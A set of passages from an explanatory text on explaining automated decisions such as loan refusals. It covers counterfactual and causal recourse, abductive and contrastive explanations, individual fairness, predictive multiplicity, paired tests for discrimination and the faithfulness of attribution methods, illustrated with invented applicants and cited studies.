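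Advice can also fail when following it changes another factor in the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that uses income and length of employment. If the lender advises an applicant to earn more, and she does so by changing jobs, her length of employment goes back to zero and the lender may refuse her again. She may not know that the lender uses length of employment, because the explanation mentioned only income.

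Causal recourse therefore searches for an action instead of a new set of inputs. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, define it as the cheapest action a for which

P(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

The expression do(a) means that the person takes action a and its consequences follow, and t is the required chance of success. To calculate Anna's own chance of success, the lender needs equations for how each factor affects the others. If it knows only which factors affect which, it has to use average effects among similar people.

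Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They consider accurate ones very difficult to build and explain to the public, and think simple counterfactuals are useful without them. This is a good argument when Anna is checking her file for mistakes, since correcting a wrongly recorded missed payment doesn't affect her income. It is weaker when she is deciding whether to change jobs.

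### How long the advice lasts

Anna may need a year to get a pay rise, and the lender may update its model in the meantime. If the lender raised the threshold from 0 to 10, she would still get the loan by cutting her debt share to 20%, which gives her a score of 60, but raising her income to €42,500 would no longer be enough.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often this happens. They trained a model, calculated advice for the people it rejected, trained the same kind of model on newer or different data, and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. The table gives the failure rates for advice from Wachter and colleagues' method, for four of the six kinds of model they tested.

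| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | Pupils, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit data, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

The middle column is weak evidence about ordinary updates, because no lender would replace a Jordanian model with a Kuwaiti one and those data sets have fewer than 130 pupils each. The other two columns are closer to real practice. On the bail data, advice based on logistic regression almost always failed, while advice based on the tree-based models did very well. On the credit data, the logistic regression advice failed much less often than the tree-based advice. Choosing a particular type of model therefore doesn't protect applicants. High accuracy doesn't either, since both logistic regression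 models for bail were right at least 94% of the time. Causal recourse also failed on the credit data, in 96% of cases for the random forest.

Rawal and colleagues also proved that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail, if updates move the model's boundary at random with no tendency in either direction. This is a problem for any method that looks for the smallest change, because such a method stops as soon as it reaches an approval. According to *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), earlier work found that advice can fail even when someone only retrains the model from different random starting values, or without one person's data.

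Robust methods leave a safety margin, with mixed success. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven of them on a neural network, using the German credit data and their corrected version. After the update, between 34% and 100% of the advice still worked, depending on the method. LARR, the method that reached 100%, found no successful changes for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about rearrests, so its score may not carry over to other problems.

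Advice can also fail when the model hasn't been updated. In simulations, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, 2024) kept the model fixed but let people's circumstances drift, as they do with inflation. Even robust causal advice failed more often as the trend grew stronger. They propose a method that accounts for the trend, but it requires a reliable forecast.

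#### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can become useless when many people follow it. König and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a model to select programmers for interviews. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or publish a lot of code on GitHub. If the company advises rejected applicants to publish more, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. The activity will then no longer indicate skill, and it will not be useful for predicting it in the next model. Applicants who earn a master's degree, by contrast, learn something by studying for it.

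They therefore recommend improvement-focused recourse, which means suggesting actions that make the person better qualified instead of actions that only change the prediction. Anna could lower her debt share by spreading her loans over more years, but she would still owe the same amount. Paying off a loan would be an improvement because she would owe less.

In a test based on college admissions, König and colleagues updated the model with data from people who had followed the advice. Acceptance among these people fell by nearly 80% for simple counterfactuals and causal recourse, and did not change for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had made superficial changes easier than real improvements, so the drop reflects an unfavourable set-up and is not a typical failure rate. Improvement-focused advice could in theory fail too, and it requires the lender to know what makes people repay.

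When the number of places is fixed, even real improvements may not help, and every applicant who gets in by improving takes a place from someone else. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) simulated a decision-maker that accepts a fixed share of applicants, usually 40%. As rejected people improve their scores, the threshold rises. Aiming for the old threshold took effort but hardly improved people's chances compared with doing nothing. Higher targets worked better but took more effort. In one test on income data, about half of the rejected applicants got in when each had a personal target, and a single higher target for everyone achieved about the same with little more than half the effort.

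### Sets of factors that guarantee or reverse a decision

Logic offers a way to explain a decision without measuring distance. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, set out two definitions from earlier work:

- An **abductive explanation**, or sufficient reason, is a minimal set of factors whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever values the others take.
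- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of factors that can reverse the decision if they change while the others stay the same.

"Minimal" means that every factor in the set is necessary. Emil, another invented applicant, earns 30, spends 30% of it on debt and has missed one payment. In this simplified example, each factor can have only Emil's value or the reference applicant's.

| Factors changed to the reference applicant's values | Rule score | Decision |
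|---|---|---|
| None | −90 | refuse |
| Missed payment | −30 | refuse |
| Income | −10 | refuse |
| Income and missed payment | 50 | approve |
| Debt | 20 | approve |

Emil's refusal has two contrastive explanations: his debt alone, and his income together with the missed payment. It also has two abductive explanations, since his debt guarantees a refusal when combined with either his income or the missed payment.

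Abductive and contrastive explanations can each be worked out from the other. To guarantee the refusal, a set of factors must include at least one from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the factors in one of those explanations could change and the lender would approve the loan. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one factor from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Programs use this duality to list both kinds.

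Vidal and Ferry describe a simple method for finding a single abductive explanation. The program starts with every factor fixed and releases them one at a time. If releasing a factor allows the decision to change, the program fixes that factor again. Otherwise, the factor stays free. This takes only one check per factor, though each check can be hard when the model is large. The method also requires an exact mathematical description of the model, so an outsider who can only submit cases can't use it.

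Formal feature attribution weights each factor by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Emil's debt gets 100%, and his income and missed payment get 50% each. By Shapley values, debt and income each lowered his score by 80 points, and the missed payment lowered it by 30. Debt and income therefore tie on Shapley values, but formal feature attribution ranks debt first because every set of factors that guarantees refusal includes it.

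Cuartas Granada and colleagues call this measure unbiased, but it depends on which values the factors may take. If Emil's income could be any amount, an income of €52,500 would get him the loan. The only abductive explanation would then be income and debt together, and the missed payment's weight would drop from 50% to zero. The measure also can't rank Anna's factors. Changing any one of them to the reference applicant's value reverses her refusal, so only all three together guarantee the refusal, and each gets a weight of 100%.

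A contrastive explanation only identifies which factors to change, while Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals also give their new values. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary from sufficient reasons among counterfactual explanations too, and finds that nearly all existing methods belong to one family, which gives sufficient reasons for individual cases.

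### Who chooses the explanation, and is it a promise?

Most refusals have several possible counterfactual explanations, and Barocas and colleagues object that the choice between them is somewhat arbitrary. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how difficult the change would be for that person. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about applicants' health, families and plans, but giving them more control over their lives in this way would invade their privacy.

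A common reply is to offer applicants several explanations, or an interactive tool, and let them choose. This seems right for Anna, who knows better than the lender whether a pay rise or a lower debt is realistic. But it reveals more of the model. Under the plain version, either €2,500 more income or two percentage points less debt would bring her exactly to the threshold. A competitor who saw both options could work out that €1,000 of income counts four-fifths as much as one percentage point of debt. Lenders who want to keep their formulas secret therefore have a reason to offer fewer options.

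A lender that chooses which change to describe can serve its own interests. Loans come with different interest rates, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender might describe the change that leads to the most profitable loan. An applicant who wants a cheap loan may need different advice. Letting people name the loan they want would solve this problem. A lender could also point to an easy change and omit a factor that nobody can alter, such as race, even if that factor weighed heavily. This is a good reason to report each factor's contribution alongside counterfactuals.

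Following advice only partly, or too eagerly, can also backfire. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone who waits too long would pass the favoured range. The lender can prevent this by requiring the model to be monotonic, meaning that moving a factor in the recommended direction never lowers the score.

Applicants may take a counterfactual explanation as a promise. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat it as one, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. This would move the risk of a model update from the applicant to the lender, which decides when to update. It would also oblige the lender to approve people who its newer model predicts will default, including some who improved their numbers without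 becoming more likely to repay. An expiry date on the promise would limit that obligation. A lender that won't make any promise should tell Anna that an income of €42,500 would have been enough on the day it refused her, but may not be enough when she applies again.

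## Why similar cases get different decisions

Anna and Ben both earn €40,000 a year and have both missed one payment. Debt payments take 22% of Anna's income and 20% of Ben's. Under the rule version of the invented lender's model, Ben scores 60 and gets the loan, while Anna scores −10 and doesn't. Anna may well want to know why two percentage points made so much difference.

### Using one case as the baseline for the other

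When the lender uses Ben as the baseline for Anna, debt accounts for the whole 70-point gap between them, as the earlier table of baselines showed. If two applicants differ in several factors, Shapley values can divide the gap among those factors, and swapping the applicants only reverses the signs. For example, Anna's debt contributes +40 when Dora is the baseline, so Dora's debt contributes −40 when Anna is the baseline.

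"Debt accounts for all 70 points" is correct but leaves out something Anna should know. The table shows the scores of people who earn 40, with different payment records, under both versions of the model.

| Version and payment record | Debt 20 | Debt 22 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule version, one missed payment (Ben and Anna) | 60 | −10 | 70 |
| Rule version, no missed payments | 60 | 50 | 10 |
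| Plain version, one missed payment | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Two extra percentage points of debt normally lower a score by 10 points. The other 60 points of difference between their scores come from the rule that a missed payment counts only if debt is above 20%. If neither of them had missed a payment, both would have got the loan. A factor that two people share can therefore be part of the reason they get different decisions. A better answer to Anna would be that the lender counted her missed payment but not Ben's because only her debt was above 20%.

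### Where the gap can come from

The simplest cause is a decision threshold that falls between two cases. In the plain version, Ben scores 0 and Anna −10, so he is approved and she is refused, although the score changes only gradually between them. Every system that turns a gradual score into a yes or no gives different decisions to some people who are almost identical. The lender can show that this is the cause by giving both scores and the threshold.

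In the rule version, the score itself changes abruptly. Ben's ICE curve for debt shows the score falling by 60.5 points between 20% and 20.1%, and by only 9.5 more between 20.1% and 22%. If the score had fallen evenly over those two percentage points, the model would be steep there but would have no jump.

The lender can find an interaction by redrawing the curve with a shared factor changed. Here, removing the missed payment makes the jump disappear. The lender has to try this with each shared factor, because comparing Anna with Ben does not show which one matters.

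Similar cases can also get different decisions because of an input that the observer did not see. Someone who knew only incomes and payment records would think Anna and Ben were identical. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that different decisions about apparently identical people raise the suspicion that the system used an unrelated feature or chance. If an investigator copies every visible entry from one file to the other and the results still differ, the cause is hidden information or randomness.

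Randomness in operation is easy to detect because submitting the same file repeatedly gives different results. With language models, a slight change of wording can have a similar effect. Randomness in training is harder to detect because a finished model may give the same answer every time, even though another run of the same training program might have produced a model that gives a different one. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 neural networks for each of several medical imaging tasks and network designs. The 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer, yet they disagreed about some patients in every task. Testing only one network would not have revealed these disagreements.

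### Different cases with the same result

Treating two very different people alike can be just as suspicious. Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggest that the decision-maker may have failed to consider an important feature. Under the rule version, an applicant with Ben's income and debt who had missed ten payments would also score 60, because the lender ignores missed payments at that level of debt.

But equal results can have other causes. Dora scores 50 under the rule version, and so does someone with an income of 40, a debt share of 22 and no missed payments. Dora's higher income offsets her higher debt, so the scores match even though the model uses both factors. The output may also be too coarse to show a difference. The reference applicant scores 100 and Ben 60, but each of them sees only "approved". To tell these causes apart, the lender can change one factor at a time and look at the score.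 If the score doesn't change, the model ignores that factor, at least for this applicant.

### Similar treatment as an inequality

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly becomes a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is how different they are for the purpose of the decision. Mx is the set of probabilities that the system gives x each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes/no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the treatment may change as people become less alike.

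Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, so the distance between them is 0.01. The system gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other, whose family is poorer, a 70% chance. The difference of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows.

The same idea works for scores if someone sets a maximum slope L:

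|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

For applicants who differ only in debt, the lender might measure distance in percentage points and set L at 5, the model's ordinary coefficient. Anna and Ben are two percentage points apart, so their scores may differ by 10. They differ by 70, or 35 points per percentage point. Raising L to 35 would allow this gap, but the jump from 20 to 20.1 is 605 points per percentage point, and the figure grows without limit as the two debts get closer. The rule version therefore breaks the condition whatever L is.

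The plain version satisfies the condition for scores but not for decisions, since approval jumps from 0% to 100% at the threshold. Fleisher mentions an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid any sharp cutoff, including a minimum driving age. Dwork and colleagues avoid the jump by letting the system decide partly at random. For example, the lender could raise the chance of approval evenly from 0% at a score of −50 to 100% at a score of 50. Under the plain version, Anna would have a 40% chance and Ben 50%. However, two people with identical files could now get different results by chance. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that stakeholders often dislike randomised decisions.

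Meeting the condition also doesn't make a system fair. Fleisher points out that a college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but capable students could still complain. The condition is more useful for exposing unfairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that notions of fairness should rest on comparisons, and that a finite amount of evidence should be enough to show any failure of individual fairness. Two files are enough to show a violation of this condition, provided everyone agrees on how similar they are.

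### Who decides what counts as similar?

That agreement is the weak point, because the lender could argue that people who spend more than 20% of their income on debt are in a different financial position from people who spend less. If it set the distance between Anna and Ben high enough, there would be no breach. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) calls the need for an agreed measure of similarity a major obstacle, because defining one seems to require solving a fairness problem first. In Fleisher's admissions example, somebody had already made the moral judgment that family wealth should not count. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) adds that similarity between people is an essentially contested idea, whose meaning varies between people and contexts.

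Fleisher doubts that a suitable measure of how similar two people are always exists. Sometimes neither of two options seems better, and a small improvement to one still doesn't make it seem better than the other. If the two had been exactly equal on a common scale, any improvement to one would have made it better. When a decision involves values that don't share a common scale, no single number can express how far apart two people are.

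Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the measure of similarity is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They reply that many institutions already use one, for example in credit scores or formulas that combine grades and test results. They want these measures to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose them. A lender cannot avoid the question, because if it refuses Anna and approves Ben, it has already decided that they differ enough to be treated differently. Publishing the measure at least lets Anna argue about it.

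Another reply is to ask people how similar individuals are. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a fair-minded human arbiter a limited number of questions about how far others are from a few representative individuals. An algorithm then extends the judgments to new people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asks comparative questions, such as whether Anna is more similar to Ben or to Dora, and uses the answers to estimate the distances between people. But according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), judgments about a small sample of pairs cannot guarantee fairness for every pair. Fleisher objects that the arbiters may share biases, in which case their mistakes will not cancel out.

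Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, tested the approach with the COMPAS data on rearrests. Ten people judged which defendants were similar, for 500 pairs in each of two groups. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they agreed more than chance would predict but still disagreed about many pairs. Sixty other people then judged how much the risk scores of similar defendants could acceptably differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical limit was 0.039 among the 30 Black respondents and 0.063 among the 30 white respondents, a difference that may be due to chance.

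When Shah trained a model with these limits instead of a looser limit of 0.10, violations fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.2%. The training test replaced some of the inputs that people had judged, so the distances no longer exactly matched their judgments. Shah also found that moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5 removed all observed violations without changing any decision. The scores became much less informative, and a defendant just above the threshold still got a different decision from one just below. A regulator who applies the condition only to scores could therefore approve a system whose decisions change as abruptly at the threshold as before.

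### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Suppose the lender derived its rule from past loans, and hardly any borrowers with a missed payment had debt shares between 20 and 25. A rule that counts missed payments only when the debt share is above 25 would fit those records about equally well. Under that rule, Anna would score 50 and get the loan. The difference between her decision and Ben's would therefore come from a choice between two rules that the data could not settle.

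Models with nearly the same accuracy can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with two yes/no features and 100 cases, 25 for each combination. If the cases were loan applicants, those with exactly one of the two features would repay and the rest would default. A model that only adds up points for each feature can be right about at most three of the four groups. Four different models achieve this, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model the lender picks.

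Marx and colleagues define two measures:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the competing models.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the present one.

In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. They also proved that discrepancy can be at most twice the present model's error rate plus the allowed loss of accuracy. With an error rate of 25% and no allowed loss, the limit is exactly 50%. More accurate models leave less room for disagreement. (Models can also agree about everyone for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) mentions two credit models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history.)

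Later studies measured disagreement in other ways. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that scored applicants to a selective American university. Singh and Castillo built alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about prisoners in Catalonia since 2009.

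| Study | Prediction | Competing models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Rearrest (COMPAS data) | All linear models within one percentage point of the best | Ambiguity 44%, discrepancy 17% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 101 random forests, each trained on a resampled data set | Self-consistency below 0.7 for about half the people and near 0.5 for almost a quarter |
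| Lockfisch and colleagues | Diagnosis from images | 50 networks with different random starting values | Not unanimous for 1.2% to 50% of cases, depending on task and network |
| Lee and colleagues | College admission | Two models, one trained on an extra year of data | Different tenths of the ranking for 73.2% of applicants |
| Singh and Castillo | Return to prison | 78 scoring formulas of similar accuracy | Not unanimous for about 30% of people; two random models disagree 9% of the time |

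These rates are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues searched for any model that would change a person's prediction, even one a developer would be unlikely to choose. Cooper and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way and counted how often the models disagreed. Half the people in their test had a self-consistency of 0.7 or lower, which means the models split about 82 to 18, or more evenly, on each of them. The admissions figure includes applicants who moved by only one tenth of the ranking. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that how large a gap between two risk scores should count as a conflict depends on the use, such as medicine or criminal justice.

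The Catalan result is the most reassuring, because the 78 formulas gave the factors very different weights but still mostly classified people the same way. Most differences involved people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped. These included that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's risk score and that error rates had to be similar across groups. Both requirements rule out many models that would otherwise be candidates.

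#### Measuring the conflict for one person

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a conflict ratio for each individual, the share of competing models that give the minority decision. If 40 of 100 models would approve Anna and 60 would refuse her, her ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5.

The developer has to vary the training data as well as the settings. In a simulation, Frohnapfel and colleagues made the outcome a coin flip for half the cases. A set of 10,000 models with varied settings, all trained on the same data set, missed much of this conflict. A set of just 200 models, each trained on a resampled data set, came fairly close to the true amount. The researchers counted models as comparable if they were up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, a generous margin that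 would tend to increase the measured conflict.

Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead calculates a consistency score from a single ensemble, a model that combines many smaller ones. The people with low scores tended to be the ones 100 separate models disagreed about most.

#### What to do about people in dispute

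Cooper and colleagues let the system abstain when its models disagree too much, so that a person can decide. This helps only if the person doesn't simply follow whichever score they see. Lee and colleagues tested this with 19,545 real applications by showing admissions officers the score from one of two models, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows an increase of about one percentage point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters and had no cutoff to apply, so a clerk with only a score and a cutoff may behave differently.

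Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 formulas. Compared with a single formula optimised for accuracy, this cut the share of people wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of people who returned to prison without being flagged from 17% to 31%. They justify the recommendation with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. The argument is harder to apply to loans, because a lender that approved every applicant accepted by at least one model would also give more people loans they could not repay.

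### Changing only the protected characteristic

In a paired test, an investigator resubmits a file with only a protected characteristic changed, as in the earlier example of race in a loan application. This tests a special case of individual fairness in which the distance between the two files is zero, so any difference in treatment is a breach. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore describes individual fairness as a generalisation of causal discrimination, an older requirement.

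If the system is partly random, the tester also needs to submit unchanged copies to see how much the output varies by itself. Comparing scores is better than comparing decisions because a penalty may change someone's score without moving them across the threshold.

If changing only the entry for a characteristic changes the result, the system uses that characteristic directly. The tester may need to try this on many files to find a difference. Suppose a lender subtracted 30 points from women's scores, but only if their debt was above 20. Changing the sex entry in Anna's file would raise her score by 30 points, but the same test on Ben's file would show no difference because his debt is not above 20.

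However, a difference isn't always evidence of wrongdoing. Dwork and colleagues mention colleges that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. Such a policy fails a paired test by design. Methods that require the same result whatever the protected entry contains rule out attempts to correct an existing disadvantage, which Fleisher sees as a drawback.

Paired tests miss proxies because they change one entry and leave the others the same. Suppose the lender ignores ethnicity but subtracts 50 points from the score of every applicant in one district, where 80% of minority applicants and 10% of other applicants live. Changing the ethnicity entry wouldn't change anyone's score, but minority applicants still lose 40 points on average, while other applicants lose 5.

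Dwork and colleagues call this discrimination based on a redundant encoding. Redlining, the denial of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is an old form of it. Online records can contain many less obvious encodings. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own stated preference would not have hidden his orientation.

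The tester could change the postcode along with the ethnicity entry, but would then have to decide which other entries to change. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes a more ambitious test, which compares a person with their counterfactual self, the person they would have been with a different protected characteristic. That person might have grown up elsewhere, gone to another school and earned a different income. Building that person's file requires a causal diagram like the one for Anna's pay rise, but with far more arrows that nobody can check directly.

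It is easier to compare real applicants who have the same income, debt share and payment record but live in different districts. In the example, their scores would differ by 50 points, which shows the district penalty without the need to change a file. The lender may object that the applicants are not really similar, because the district helps to predict repayment. Answering that objection requires deciding whether a person's neighbours should count when a lender judges their credit.

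## Whether the reported weights are true to the model

Anna scores −10 under both versions of the invented lender's model, but her missed payment contributes −60 points in the plain version and −30, by Shapley values, in the rule version. If the lender used the rule version but sent her the plain version's weights, the weights would add up to the right score but misdescribe the model, and Anna could not tell this from her score.

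An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system behaves. Researchers test this by changing inputs and running the model again, or by trying the explanation method on problems where they know the true weights.

### Changing the inputs and checking the result

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares eight published tests that change inputs. A deletion test removes the factors that an explanation names, which should change the score a lot if the explanation is faithful. A retention test keeps only those factors, which should leave the score close to the original. In Anna's case, removing a factor can again mean giving it the reference applicant's value. The table shows how three one-word explanations of her refusal perform under the rule version.

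| Factor named as the reason | Deletion: points gained when only this factor is removed | Retention: points lost when only this factor is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 |
| Debt | 70 | 10 |
| Missed payment | 60 | 0 |

The missed payment scores higher than income as an explanation on the deletion test. It scores lowest of the three on the retention test, because a missed payment has no effect on someone with a debt share of 20.

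According to the paper, such conflicts come from an ambiguity rather than from measurement errors. "The missed payment was the reason" can mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, and only the first is true of Anna. An evaluator has to decide which meaning the explanation has before choosing a test. If Anna is checking her file for mistakes, she needs to know what the refusal depended on, so deletion is the right test.

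Deletion can miss factors when each is enough on its own to produce the decision. If only Emil's income or only his missed payment is changed to the reference value, he is still refused, so a deletion test on the decision gives neither factor any weight. Yet changing both gets him the loan. Deletion and retention can also create impossible cases, and are then as unreliable as shuffling a factor's values.

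Another kind of test checks the size of each contribution. If debt contributes −40, removing it should raise the score by 40. The next table shows this check for two sets of contributions under the rule version: the Shapley values (income −40, debt −40, missed payment −30) and integrated gradients (income −40, debt −10, missed payment −60).

| Factors removed | Real rise in score | Predicted from Shapley values | Predicted from integrated gradients |
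|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Debt | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Missed payment | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Income and debt | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| Income and missed payment | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Debt and missed payment | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Integrated gradients is exactly right four times out of six, and the Shapley values twice. The average error is 20 points for both. The average squared error is lower for the Shapley values, at 600 compared with 1,200 for integrated gradients. This is not independent evidence for the Shapley values, because Kernel SHAP chooses its contributions to minimize that same squared error.

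A tester can also try small changes. If Anna's debt share falls from 22% to 21%, her score rises by 5 points. If each method's debt contribution is spread evenly over the two percentage points between Anna and the reference applicant, the predicted rise is 5 points for integrated gradients and 20 for the Shapley values. But a tester who tried only changes this small would miss the jump in score at a debt share of 20%, and would approve an explanation that left it out.

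### Problems with known weights

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, built a benchmark for which the correct answers are known. It has three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 cases and 20 inputs, of which only five or six affect the outcome. The formula for the outcome is a weighted sum in one task, mostly curves in another, and mostly products of inputs in the third. Katakam trained neural networks on the tasks and compared five explanation methods, including the new AGOP-IxG, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output after filtering out directions in which the network's output rarely varies.

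The first figure in each cell is the rank correlation between the method's weights and the true weights. It is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The percentage is the share of the total weight that the method gave to inputs the formula doesn't use.

| Method | Weighted sum | Curves | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
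| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| Slope times input | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |

AGOP-IxG led on both of these measures, but no method was best in every setting. LIME was slightly better at picking out the five most important inputs in the weighted-sum task. Katakam also tested the methods on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. These tests replaced the factors that each method ranked highest with their averages, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. Integrated gradients did best on the income data, where AGOP-IxG came last, and LIME did best on the credit card data. All the differences were small.

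In the products task, even the best method gave 40% of the weight to irrelevant inputs, but this may not be entirely due to flaws in the methods. The true weights describe the formula that produced the data, and the network may have learned something else. In the two harder tasks, the networks got all their training cases right but only about 85% of new ones. They had therefore memorised some random noise and may have used the irrelevant inputs. A method that correctly reported this would score lower. In those tasks, Katakam also defined the true weight of an input as the formula's slope times the input, which may favour methods that work in a similar way.

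The retraining test measures the accuracy of a new network, which can use a correlated factor in place of the missing one. Its accuracy may therefore hardly fall, even if the original network relied heavily on the missing factor.

### Methods that disagree about the same model

Analysts who explain a real model have no known correct explanation to check against, so they often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always compared methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

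The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods, using data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. The COMPAS data has only seven factors, but for a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words in each article at the same rank. Disagreement usually increased with the number of factors, and it was similar or greater for neural networks compared with logistic regression.

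Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and does not mean that any of them is wrong. On the tabular data, the methods that report slopes agreed with each other, and so did the two that multiply slopes by the inputs, but the two groups disagreed strongly. This is to be expected, because slopes are coefficients and slopes multiplied by inputs are contributions, and the two differ even in the lender's plain version. An analyst who treats both as "importance" will mistake this difference for a conflict.

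Practitioners had no reliable way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. Participants mostly chose a method because of its theory or publication date, because its answer matched their intuition, or because they thought it suited tabular data. Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. Choosing the more intuitive explanation is especially risky if the purpose is to find out whether the model does something unexpected.

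A method can also give different explanations of the same decision when it is run again. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME when a person's age enters the model as a range instead of an exact number. The weight of age changed 3 to 14 times as much under SHAP as under LIME, though part of that difference may come from how the two methods define a weight. When the researchers repeated the same explanation, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, which a single run would not show. LIME's rankings differed more between two runs with nothing changed than between the two ways of recording age.

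### Models that agree on the result and differ on the reasons

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used the same method, SHAP, to explain different kinds of model. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets. Average accuracy was 79% for logistic regression and 82% to 83% for the tree-based models. The study explained only cases where all five models made the same prediction, which gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models.

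In 35% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Both kinds of model rated one defendant in the COMPAS data as high-risk, but the factor with the most weight was prior convictions (38%) in the boosted-tree model and age (42%) in logistic regression.

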